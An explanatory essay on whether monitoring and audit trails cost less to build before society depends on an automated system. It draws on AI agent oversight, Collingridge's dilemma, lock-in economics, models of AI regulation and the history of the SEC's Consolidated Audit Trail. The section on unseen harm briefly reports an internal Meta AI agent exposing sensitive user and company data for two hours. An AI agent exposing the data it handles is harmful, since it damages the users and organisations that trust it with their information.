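# Why oversight is cheaper to install before people depend on an automated system

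## What does it mean to install oversight early or late?

Many engineers and regulators think that building monitoring into an automated system before people depend on it costs less, and covers more of what the system does, than adding it later. Once a country's phone calls or share trades run through the system, nobody can switch it off for a week to add monitoring.

A current version of the claim concerns AI systems that act with little supervision. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that the cybersecurity industry has already learned that monitoring built after a breach is "always more expensive than monitoring built in advance". Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed such systems in power grids, vehicles, supercomputing and communication networks.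 They expect that, without a standard agreed beforehand, the first audit rule to cover all these fields will probably come only after an incident forces it, and engineers will then have to add records to systems already in use. Srikumar and Nguyen give no figures to support "always", and Al-Refai and colleagues are making a forecast. The claim is plausible, but it needs to be stated more precisely before anyone can test it.

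### The vocabulary

An automated system is load-bearing, like a wall that holds up the floor above, when others depend on it so heavily that nobody can stop or change it without serious loss. One example is the card-payment network in a town where few people carry cash.

Oversight means that someone other than the person operating a system can see what it does and act on what they see. A dispatcher who follows buses on a map has oversight because they can radio the drivers, which a passenger looking at the same map can't do. Observability is narrower and means that an outsider can reconstruct what the system did from the records and signals it produces, as an accountant can reconstruct a café's day from the till roll and bank deposits.

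The till roll is a simple audit trail, and so is a parcel's tracking history. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that links each action to whoever took it and to the actions before and after. *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a trail usually records when an event happened, which user it belongs to, which program or command started it, and what the result was. According to the handbook, somebody also has to review the trail in good time and protect it, because intruders may edit the log to cover their tracks.

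To retrofit is to add a capability to a system already in use, such as running a ventilation pipe through a finished house. The difficulty depends partly on the installed base, meaning the existing equipment, software and contracts that the change would have to reach. A country that wanted a new shape of wall socket would have to replace or adapt every socket, plug and appliance in its homes. The difficulty also depends on whether one or a few actors hold a control point, a position from which they can impose a change on everyone else. A landlord who replaces the front-door lock of a block of flats makes every tenant carry a new key. Browser makers and stock exchanges hold comparable positions, so a large installed base does not always mean a slow change.

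### AI agents and the messages between them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. Definitions differ, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not choose among them. It selects products using four properties: the system works with little human supervision, breaks a broad goal into smaller ones, changes things in the world beyond the conversation, and handles vague instructions and new tasks. In practice, its requirements include being able to use tools reliably at least three times without a person directing each step.

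Agent-to-agent communication consists of the messages and task hand-offs between such agents, which different organisations often run. A2A is an open standard for these exchanges. In an example from the A2A Project's *What is A2A?*, a user asks an assistant to plan a trip abroad, and the assistant may need one agent each for flights, hotels and tours, and another for currency and travel warnings. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), each agent publishes a card stating what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and hands over the task with no person in between. The sequence of hand-offs from the traveller to the agent that pays for the room is a delegation chain. If the room is in the wrong city, several companies may hold the evidence of what went wrong, though the traveller has dealt only with the assistant.

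### Three separate claims

"Earlier is cheaper" usually bundles three claims, and a case can bear out one of them while refuting another.

Most plainly, the same capability costs more when people add it late. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the soil, is an everyday example. According to the EPA's *Radon-Resistant New Construction for Home Buyers*, a builder typically pays $250 to $750 to make a new house resistant to the gas, and much more to fix a problem later. An older leaflet in the online collection P2 InfoHouse lists costs of $350 to $500 during construction and $800 to $2,500 in an existing home. By those figures, a retrofit is roughly 1.6 to 7 times as expensive, which is a real but not ruinous difference.

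Oversight installed late may also cover only the new equipment, or only the operators willing to cooperate, and leave the rest of the system unmonitored. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues similarly that in an epidemic, lockdowns and border closures are easiest to justify early, when they can still contain the disease, even though officials then know least about it. After the disease has spread, the same measures achieve less. If monitoring works the same way, installing it late reduces its benefit, and a comparison of installation costs would not show that loss.

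The last claim, a political one, is that late installation tends to wait for a disaster, because nobody wants to pay for a monitor, or pass a mandate (a legal duty to install or keep one), until something has visibly gone wrong. Al-Refai and colleagues predict this for audit trails. The claim could be true even where retrofits are cheap and complete. A regulator with a good control point might be able to add monitoring to an entire industry in a month for very little money, but start only after an accident.

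### What goes on the bill

The cost of building the monitor is the easiest to find and often the only one people quote. A full estimate includes at least four others.

Monitors cost money to run. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check the identity and credit history of new clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the records becomes impractical. Checking the agents' actions automatically adds computing costs, and people then have to review the alerts. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of staff in monitoring centres report burnout. A firm that installs monitoring early pays these costs for more years than one that installs it late, and may pay a higher rate. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which screen a model's output for breaches of policy, at first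 added 23% to computing costs and now add about 1%, because a light check covers all traffic and the expensive one runs only on what looks risky. A firm that had waited would have avoided the years when the classifiers cost most. But Anthropic presumably found the saving because it had a working system to improve.

Oversight also requires coordination among the several companies that hold the bank's records and do not share them. They have to agree on a format, who may read which records, and how long to keep them. Fewer parties have to agree when a system is new, but they also know less about what they will need and may make the wrong choices.

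The harm from installing oversight late includes whatever goes unseen while no monitor exists. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone noticed. That duration could be recorded because someone did notice. When nobody is watching, the harm is nearly impossible to measure, so estimates of the effects of delay tend to leave it out.

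Finally, people can misuse the monitor. A log of what users do also holds private information about them. NIST's examples include keystroke records that capture private e-mail and audit trails that preserve old and new versions of tax records. The wider coverage promised by early installation increases this risk, because it gives a thief or an overly curious official more to look at, and for longer.

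### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the standard theoretical statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The best-known wording, quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge goes on to say that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

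*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later, the damage was obvious, but cars had become hard to change because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. A load-bearing system is one that has reached this later stage.

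Collingridge thought better prediction would not help. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Monitoring is central to this advice, and he defined it as "scrutiny of a decision's real consequences with the aim of finding error". Later readers often stop at monitoring, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance tolerates error, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. These measures matter because finding an error is of little use if people have no way to correct it.

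Croy doubts that early monitoring escapes the dilemma, even though its purpose is to supply the knowledge that is missing at the start. He argues that nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring for air pollution, because nobody had the foresight or the instruments. A developer also has to decide how much error detection to buy, which depends on how bad the errors will be, and Collingridge says no one can know that.

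The objection is a good one, but it seems to apply more to some monitors than to others. Someone has to suspect lead in the air before installing a sensor for it, whereas a number plate identifies a car whatever it was used for. General records of who did what, and when, are useful against harms that nobody has named yet, so the case for installing them early is stronger than the case for early detectors of particular harms. Croy's question about quantity still applies, because someone has to choose which actions to record, and a bank that tries to record all of them runs into the drawbacks described above.

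Control has also succeeded more often than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, shows that control of such risks generally did catch up, although regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up. The pollutants were familiar substances even when the machines were new, and the argument for controls became easier to win as traffic grew. In nuclear power and civil aviation, where a few competent organisations run much of the equipment, monitoring was part of the system's design. For pollution, the article counts catching up as success only if the damage done in the meantime is reversible. The car is therefore as good an example of late control working as it is of the dilemma, if one sets aside the pollution people breathed in the meantime.

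### A fair test

Researchers have tested a similar belief, long held by programmers, that an error costs more to fix the longer it stays in a project. In a small survey reported in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016), practitioners agreed with a version of this rule more than with any of the ten others. When Menzies and colleagues traced the citations for the rule, nearly all led back to a single 1981 book and its related works. Older charts showed costs rising forty-fold or a hundred-fold before the software reached its users.

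They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged the time they spent on each task. Design errors took a median of 11 minutes to fix in the first design review and 14 minutes in acceptance testing, near the end. Errors in the requirements took 13 minutes in the first review and 33 when programmers joined the parts together, but the times varied so widely that the difference was not statistically significant. Only one comparison showed a significant increase, which was threefold.

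This study is close to the kind of evidence that would count against the claim about oversight, but its data stop before delivery, when no customer yet relied on the software. It is therefore evidence that time alone need not raise costs, but it leaves open whether dependence does. The projects were also mostly small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all used one disciplined development method, promoted by the institute that employed two of the researchers. Menzies and colleagues do relay reports from engineers at Toshiba and IBM that on large projects an error cost 137 or 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but the underlying figures are not available to check.

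The strongest evidence against the claim that early oversight is cheaper would be a case where someone added monitoring to a system people already depended on, at about what it would have cost early and with nearly full coverage, before any disaster forced the decision. Early monitors that recorded the wrong things would also count against the claim, because their owners paid for them and then paid again to replace them.

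Comparing early and late costs means little unless the capability is the same in both cases. Late projects often cover more traffic, meet stricter rules and serve more agencies than anything people would have built at the start. Much of their cost would have arisen whenever the work began, and only the rest is due to lateness. The radon prices show how easily a comparison can stop being like for like. The leaflet compares the same features in new and existing houses, whereas the EPA compares a precaution in a new house with the repair of a known problem in an old one. Some of the new houses would never have had a problem, so the comparison has to account for how often the precaution is wasted.

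Systems without early oversight are rarely free of all oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from the history of the internet that early design choices shape later governance, and that the chance to make them may not stay open. But it also concludes from the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program that disrupted the early internet in 1988, that courts apply existing law where specific rules are missing. A fair comparison of early and late oversight therefore has to include what the courts were already doing before the late oversight was installed.

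Clean versions of this test are rare because nobody builds a stock market or a telephone network twice, once with monitoring and once without. The closest substitute is a case where one rule required the same capability in new and old equipment at the same time, and someone recorded the cost of each.

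## Why would late installation cost more, and when is waiting still better?

Installing a monitor late can cost more for several reasons, and one may apply to a system without the others. The distinction matters because a software update can remove some of these costs, while only a law or a payment can remove others.

### What makes a retrofit expensive

The most obvious reason is that someone has to reach every unit already in use, which is expensive mainly when it can't be done remotely. Suppose a firm has sold 10,000 lift controllers and now wants each one to log its movements. At the factory, the extra memory chip would have cost $5. The chip still costs $5 now, but a technician also has to visit each lift, at $100 a visit. The delay adds only the $1 million for visits, since the firm would have had to buy the chips anyway. If the controllers already have spare memory and an internet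 connection, most of that $1 million disappears. According to the discussion under Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), customers have to send a device back or wait for a visit if it has no connection, while updating the software inside a connected device is cheap, although secure delivery costs something too.

Unlike a lift, a hospital's drug-dispensing system can't stop for an afternoon while engineers add a monitor. They have to run the old version beside the new one, compare the results, move one ward at a time and keep the option of switching back. Even if the monitor is a few lines of code, they pay for two systems during the changeover. Side effects add to the risk. *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (Hughes, 1991) describes how shipbuilders disturbed the magnetic compass when they replaced wooden hulls with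 iron ones and installed electric motors. Longer firing ranges magnified the resulting errors in gunnery, and inventors such as Elmer Sperry had to develop a new kind of compass. Engineers who add a monitor to a working system may also disturb parts they didn't mean to change, and they would rather find that out before anyone depends on the system.

Separately built parts also tend to name things differently. A clinic may file a patient under an insurance number, while a pharmacy uses a surname and date of birth. To trace a prescription through both, someone has to match the two files and will get some of the matches wrong. Ten organisations have 45 pairs of files to reconcile. If they had agreed on one patient number at the start, each would have adapted only its own system, making ten changes in total. Agreeing late still brings the number down to ten, but it doesn't repair the old records,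 so the delay reduces coverage as well as adding work.

In many systems, nobody can order the change. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains that railway companies are reluctant to change their gauge unless neighbouring lines do too, so a change requires coordination on top of the expense of moving the rails. London's electricity supply early in the twentieth century was an extreme case. According to Hughes, the city had 65 electrical utilities, 10 frequencies and 32 voltage levels for transmission alone, when Chicago had a single system. He found nothing wrong with the engineers or their machines. The fragmentation was partly a product of early oversight, because Parliament had passed laws since 1882 that kept electricity within the boundaries of local governments, which could not have regulated a system that spread beyond them.

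Firms can also get stuck with an old standard when each would be willing to switch to a better one. *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (1985) shows that this does not happen if all the firms have the same preferences and complete information, but it may if their information is incomplete. Where the change has to be gradual, whoever moves first also bears most of the cost of being temporarily incompatible. An actor with a control point can spare the others from having to guess whether anyone will follow.

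Finally, someone may be profiting from the present arrangement. Suppose nine of the ten warehouse owners on a freight route agree to share their records, but the tenth, whose yard all the goods pass through, demands a large fee. Before the route existed, the planners could have avoided that yard. Some of the fee is a transfer that uses up no labour or materials, but the installer still has to pay it, and it may stop the project. Farrell and Klemperer, in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that dominant firms with many existing customers often earn more when rival products don't work together, and that firms therefore probably choose incompatibility too often. A firm doesn't need a monopoly to be reluctant to change. Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to abandon products in which it had invested skill and capital.

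### Lock-in and momentum

Economists call it lock-in when a choice persists because so much else has adapted to it. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history David (1985) recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The layout emerged from attempts to stop the metal arms of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that didn't need the layout were appearing. The industry was still settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, despite these alternatives.

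David attributes QWERTY's persistence to three conditions. First, a typewriter was worth more if typists knew its layout. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made the skill more attractive to learners. Third, retraining typists who had learned another layout was expensive, while manufacturers of other machines could switch layouts cheaply, so the manufacturers switched. Something similar may hold for monitoring, where the equipment is sometimes easy to alter but the habits and agreements around it are hard to change.

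David uses a model by the economist W. Brian Arthur and others to show how a small lead can settle such a contest. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour, so after a first red draw the chance of red rises from one half to two thirds. In versions where the advantage of being ahead grows without limit, one colour's share approaches 100%. Nobody can predict which colour it will be, and the earliest draws have the most influence.

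Critics have called the keyboard story a myth. They doubt that the rival Dvorak layout was much better, although David cites US Navy experiments in the 1940s in which retraining a group of typists paid for itself within ten days. The mechanism could operate even if QWERTY was as good as any other layout, but then the lock-in did little harm. The theory is a reason to install oversight early, because a system that develops without records may stay that way. It is also a reason for caution, because a poor record format that everyone adopts early may be as hard to replace as a keyboard layout.

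Hughes's broader idea of technological momentum, as *The Technological Infrastructure of Science* summarises it, is that mature technological systems gain a degree of autonomy from the culture around them. *Momentum*, an introduction to the concept, attributes this partly to large companies buying up their smaller suppliers and trying to control the unions that represent their workers. When a regulator arrives late, people who might once have supported a change may already work for the system. But in *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview article, Hughes calls technology quite tamable, and the article recalls the small-town councils that held up electrification in Victorian England for years.

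### The case for waiting

One reason to wait is that money spent on a monitor is largely unrecoverable, and a person who waits may learn that the monitor is unnecessary or that a different one would be better. Economists call the value of keeping this choice open "option value", and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck published the textbook treatment of the theory in 1994.

A hypothetical port can buy container scanners now for $10 million. Two kinds of container tag are in use, and one will replace the other within a year. Scanners bought today have an even chance of being the wrong kind, in which case the port must buy again. Buying now therefore costs $15 million on average, while waiting costs $10 million plus any losses from smuggling in the meantime. If those losses are below $5 million, the port should wait.

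The port could also buy one scanner and try it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, compares full deployment with a limited pilot and with waiting. Waiting keeps the company flexible but teaches it nothing about its own operations. A pilot costs something but provides that knowledge, and the company can still abandon the project. The paper also cites earlier work warning that a staged decision counts as an option only if the person waiting has a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses and a real decision still to make. Anyone who postpones oversight may fail the first two conditions, because the power to intervene may not last and unobserved harm has no obvious limit.

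Whether to wait depends largely on whether learning is faster than the damage. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a climate example in which a planner can cut emissions now or wait for better information about how strongly the climate responds. The information is valuable, but emissions are largely irreversible, so the planner should act at once if the harm from waiting is large enough. Waiting can be the best policy when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning combined with a risk of rapid tipping favours acting early.

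### Models of when to regulate

Economists have applied this reasoning to new technologies, mostly with AI in mind. Their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors in which society can learn about the risks of a new technology over time. In their model, the best path of adoption is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, presumably because a mistake then does more damage. Unregulated firms adopt the technology at the wrong pace when they do not bear all the damage they cause. Applying the same rule to every sector helps, but it generally doesn't produce the best outcome.

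Some harms appear only when people use the technology. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, therefore propose that the regulator first choose between releasing a program immediately and testing it in a sandbox, under controlled conditions. After a test, the regulator would release or withdraw the program based on the results. In their model, this two-stage approach achieves the best outcome for society, whereas a tax equal to the harm does not, because developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe what the developers expect. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI*, Rebelo explains that banning only the most dangerous applications is also insufficient, because a program that looked low-risk at first can still have very bad consequences.

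In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a firm can scale it up but never back down. The firm is more eager to scale than society is, either because others bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale in each period, revises the cap as information arrives, and leaves the firm free to choose within it. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm may privately know and however strong its bias. The rough intuition is that when a firm this eager goes slower than the limit, it has a good reason, such as keeping its options open in case bad news arrives. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this policy is also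 the only one with that guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later without having made a binding promise.

All three models assume that the regulator's power stays the same over time. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, drops that assumption. He follows the economist Joshua Gans in supposing that people learn about harm mainly by letting the industry grow, and adds that a growing industry gains employees, money and public sympathy, which it can use to block rules. Policymakers may therefore lose the ability to regulate before they learn what rules are needed. As a warning, he cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Callander suggests giving a specific agency authority in advance, or regulating the industry's structure so that the firms with the most money are separate from those with the most jobs. He does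 not estimate how quickly political power grows, so his argument shows a danger in waiting but not the date by which policymakers would need to act.

An intervention may instead improve with time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), on pacing AI development, discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. The paper allows for safety research becoming more productive, so that a month of it would be more useful once researchers know better what to look for. It also allows for some of the knowledge failing to carry over.

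These models are about restraining a technology, and none of them includes the cost of a monitor. Several do require someone to be watching. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can see how far the firm has scaled, and a sandbox is useless unless someone records what happens inside it. If people must observe a system to learn about it, a good argument for regulating later may also be an argument for observing sooner. But spending on a monitor may prove to be a mistake, so it needs its own calculation.

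### A simple rule

E is the cost of installing oversight early, and L is the cost of installing it late. H is the preventable harm that occurs while nobody can see what the system does. p is the chance that oversight proves necessary, and m is the chance that the early design is useless and someone has to start again.

Whoever waits pays nothing if oversight proves unnecessary, and otherwise pays for the late installation and suffers the harm. The expected cost of waiting is p(L + H). Whoever installs early pays E in any event. If oversight is needed and the early design is useless, they also pay L and suffer H, which adds pm(L + H), on the assumption that the two chances are independent. Early installation is therefore cheaper when

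E < p(1 − m)(L + H).

The factor p(1 − m) is the chance that the early monitor is both needed and usable. The early installer pays E for that chance of avoiding all the costs of installing late.

The following figures are invented. With E = 10, L = 50 and H = 30, the expected costs are:

| Chance oversight is needed (p) | Chance early design is useless (m) | Install early | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
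| 0.5 | 0.4 | 26 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 38 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 16.4 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 21.2 | 16 |

Installing early is clearly better in the top row, and waiting is clearly better in the bottom row, even though late installation costs five times as much in both. The middle rows are close to a tie. Someone who knows only that retrofits are expensive can't yet tell which row applies to them.

Early installation can be the better choice even if late installation costs no more. In the top row, if L were 10, the same as E, installing early would cost 18 and waiting would cost 20, with the difference due entirely to harm. Without unseen harm, late installation would have to cost more than 3.3 times as much as early installation to justify hurrying. Some of the radon prices would exceed that ratio, but not all.

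Among other omissions, the rule treats money spent in the distant future as equal to money spent today. With a discount rate of 5% a year, early installation in the top row would lose its advantage if all the late costs fell due on a single date about 18 years away. The rule also ignores misuse of the monitor. Installing it early gives thieves and officials more years of data to abuse, and in the top row an expected extra loss of more than 14 would make waiting the better choice.

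The rule also assumes that a design either works or has to be replaced entirely, but engineers may reuse part of a failed one. In the bottom row, reuse would have to save about three quarters of the late cost before early installation became cheaper. Lock-in has the opposite effect, because having to replace a bad early design that everyone has adopted may raise L.

### The analogy from software

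People who argue for early action often borrow a figure for the late premium from software engineering. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, write that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than during requirements and design. If the same ratio held for oversight, L would be 1,000 in the example above, and installing early would cost less even in the bottom row, at 154 compared with 206.

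The figure goes back to Barry Boehm's curve of rising repair costs. *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1983) bases the curve on results from TRW, the defence contractor where he worked, and from IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. His explanation is that a mistake found late has already spread through the design, the code, the documentation and the training material, and somebody has to rework and retest them all. The curve combines results from different companies, without a single measure of cost. For two of the sources, Menzies and colleagues could not tell whether cost meant working time or money, and the original data points are unpublished. The later literature is sometimes weaker still. Of nine references that one paper had listed as studies of error costs, Menzies and colleagues found that only one used real project data and four were fictitious examples.

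Boehm later qualified the figure. He and Basili added the word "often" partly because the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They also report that good architecture can greatly reduce the increase in cost, even in large critical systems, by confining most repairs to small, separate modules.

The study of 171 projects by Menzies and colleagues, which found only one significant increase, of threefold, had a more uniform design. Coaches checked the developers' time logs, and each defect's record listed the phases in which it was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects dealt with there, then compared early phases with late ones. Neither typical defects nor the slowest tenth showed anything like the growth in Boehm's curve. Times varied so much that the statistical tests could easily have missed a modest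 rise, though hardly a hundredfold one.

Shape of Code reports a modest rise in repair time for mistakes found later, based on 7,000 defects in one project that developed safety-critical software. Repair time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and finding it, so a mistake found after four times as many phases took about twice as long to fix. The post adds that detecting mistakes early also has a cost, which people who recommend it tend to overlook.

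The data on the 171 projects stop before delivery, so they could reflect almost none of the reasons retrofits are expensive. The developers did not have to visit customers' equipment, keep a service running or persuade a rival firm. The results do undermine the habit of treating a hundredfold premium as a law of engineering that also applies to oversight.

Menzies and colleagues think that late changes may still cost more for what they call baseline architecture, such as the overall design of an aircraft carrier. Smaller teams, they think, can change the lift controls or radar displays later at much less expense. Oversight could work the same way. People could build only the parts that everything else will rely on early, such as shared identifiers and a place to attach a monitor, and add the monitor once they know what it should detect.

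Suppose, again with invented figures, that this preparation costs 2 and reduces the late cost from 50 to 20. With p = 0.2 and m = 0.7, the expected total is 12, compared with 16 for waiting and 21.2 for installing everything early. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.4, it is 27, slightly more than the 26 for full early installation. The calculation assumes that the preparation itself is done correctly, but Parliament arguably got it wrong for London's electricity in 1882.

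## What did it cost to build one audit trail for US stock trading after trading was automated?

Exchanges and brokers in the US automated stock trading over several decades, each numbering orders in its own way, before regulators required a single record covering all of them. That record is the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, a database that lets regulators trace orders for US shares and share options across all the places where they trade. In 2016 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, expected the database to cost about $55.8 million a year. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. Starting late probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

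### From blue sheets to one database

For decades, regulators who wanted to know who had bought a share sent brokers a questionnaire on blue paper. On 19 October 1987, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. In January 1988, a presidential task force led by the banker Nicholas Brady recommended information systems that would record the time of each trade and the name of the final customer across the related markets in shares, options and futures.

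Regulators got a more modest system. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), they worked with the exchanges in the late 1980s to turn the paper form into an electronic one because trading had grown so much. Brokers still sent data only on request, and the electronic blue sheet listed only completed trades, omitting orders that traders had changed or cancelled. When the SEC (2012) adopted the rule that created the CAT, it complained that blue sheets lacked the time of execution, which Brady's task force had asked for nearly 25 years earlier.

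Two fuller trails came out of legal settlements. In 1996, a settled order required the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a time-ordered record of orders and trades in Nasdaq shares. A similar order in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to do the same for options. Both trails fit the political claim that oversight comes only after something has gone wrong. Each covered only part of the market, so staff had to combine them with other sources to see all of it.

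In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, nearly $1 trillion of stock market value vanished and then returned. Schiffrin (2025), in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, recalls that some shares fell to $1 while others traded above $100,000, and that the SEC took months to work out what had happened. Staff from the SEC and the futures regulator published their joint account on 30 September, almost five months later.

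The SEC was probably already working on the CAT rule when the crash happened. It proposed the rule on 26 May, twenty days later, which is hardly enough time to draft such a detailed proposal. Schiffrin, who works for Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the crash the impetus for the CAT, but the crash may only have made the rule easier to adopt.

Rule 613 ordered the exchanges and the brokers' association, by then renamed FINRA, to design a system together. The SEC (2016) put their plan out for comment in April 2016 and approved it that November. In April 2020, it let brokers start reporting in five phases. The exchanges and FINRA declared the CAT fully implemented on 15 July 2024, twelve years after the rule and fourteen after the crash. More than four of those twelve years passed before the SEC approved the plan, so a good part of the delay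 came before the main construction work.

### How the database reconstructs an order

Brokers and exchanges record an event each time they receive, pass on, change, cancel or carry out an order. Under the 2012 rule, they have until 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day to send these events to the central database, which a FINRA subsidiary runs.

The events are useful only if the clocks that time them roughly agree. Under the SEC's latest proposal, as described in Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), most business clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years. But two clocks that meet the stricter limit can still differ by 100 milliseconds.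 Traders can cancel a quote in a few milliseconds or less, so timestamps from different firms can't always show which event came first.

The database therefore links events by their order numbers, in what the exchanges' plan calls a daisy chain. Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A numbers the order A17 and passes it to broker B, and both report the hand-off under a number they share. Broker B numbers its own order B902, then sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another, under numbers that both sides report. The database matches the two reports of each hand-off until it has linked all the events, then gives them a common identifier. If broker B reports one number wrongly, the chain breaks there, and a regulator may see a trade on an exchange without seeing which investor's order led to it.

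The SEC originally proposed a simpler arrangement in 2010. Every order would have carried a single identifier from beginning to end, and firms would have reported in real time and in one format. After brokers and exchanges objected to the cost and difficulty, the SEC dropped all three requirements. It let firms keep their own numbering as long as the central database could link each order's events afterwards.

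The change is probably the clearest example in the system of the effect of starting late. In a new market, a common order number is just one more field in a message that everyone has to write software for anyway. By 2010, thousands of brokers had systems that would have needed changing. The SEC avoided some of that expense by having a central computer rebuild links that firms could have preserved from the start.

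Still, the daisy chain works far better than the methods it replaced. To combine older sources, staff had to convert them to the same format and then find what the SEC calls key fields, details that appear in both records and identify the same event. Some pairs of records shared no such details, or only ones too coarse to identify the event.

A blue sheet might show that a customer bought 500 shares at $40.10 on a certain day, but not at what time. The exchange's record might show thirty purchases of 500 shares at that price that day, all precisely timed, but without customer names. The investigator then can't tell which purchase was the customer's. If both records included the same order number, the investigator could match them immediately. Otherwise, someone has to phone the broker, and may then have to phone every other firm that handled the order.

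### Where the extra money went

The cost of building the CAT is harder to establish than the cost of running it. In 2010, the SEC estimated that creating the trail would cost about $4 billion, based on averages for very large market systems developed from scratch. The estimate assumed that the new trail could not build on existing ones. After the SEC dropped real-time reporting and the single format, it conceded that this method might no longer be suitable and postponed a full analysis until the exchanges had a detailed plan. Nobody built the system that the SEC had priced in 2010, so the $4 billion should not be counted as a cost of the CAT.

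Some of the actual construction costs are still in dispute. In May 2026, the exchange operator Cboe set fees to recover certain CAT costs from before 2022 that nobody had yet invoiced (Federal Register, 2026). The annual budgets are better documented, but they cover only the central system, not what each broker spends to record and report its own orders.

The SEC's 2026 release provides most of the figures needed to compare the plan with the outcome:

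| | Earlier figure | Later figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost, before recent cuts | $55.8 million (2016 estimate) | over $248 million (first 2025 budget) | 4.4 |
| Annual cost, after recent cuts | $55.8 million (2016 estimate) | about $156 million (2026 budget) | 2.8 |
| Data handled in a year | 14.6 trillion records (2016 plan) | 154 trillion events (2024) | 10.5 |
| Options quotes on a median day | 8.8 billion (January 2017) | 243.8 billion (March 2025) | 28 |

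The third row compares records with events, which may not be the same thing. The SEC treats them as comparable when it says volumes have far exceeded the estimate, but it does not give a conversion. Still, the growth would disappear only if each record in the original estimate contained more than ten events. The options figures use the same unit at both dates and show even faster growth, though they cover only one kind of data.

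If costs had risen in proportion to data, the 2025 budget would have been around $590 million. The actual budget was well under half of that, so each unit of data apparently cost less than planned. Growth in trading could therefore explain the entire overrun, unless a planned record held more than about 2.4 of today's events. The calculation is crude, because some costs don't depend on volume and computing prices changed, but the fourfold increase can be explained without assuming that the work was late.

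A more basic reason not to blame lateness for the overrun is that the SEC's 2016 estimate of $55.8 million already included the cost of starting late, at least as far as anyone could foresee it. Everyone knew by then that the system would have to reach thousands of existing firms. The overrun measures how far the forecast was wrong, not how much cheaper the same trail would have been in 1988 or 1996.

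Growth in trading would have strained an early system too, and probably more severely. Engineers who designed a database for the volumes of the late 1980s would have had to replace or enlarge it many times before it could hold trillions of events. Nasdaq's 1996 trail gives some idea of how an earlier system might have fared. FINRA extended it first to shares traded off the exchanges and later to all listed shares, and retired it in September 2021, once it judged the CAT reliable enough. The trail was used for more than two decades before the industry paid for a replacement. The rule for choosing between early and late installation assigns the early design a single chance of failure, so it does not account for a design that is useful for a long time and then becomes obsolete.

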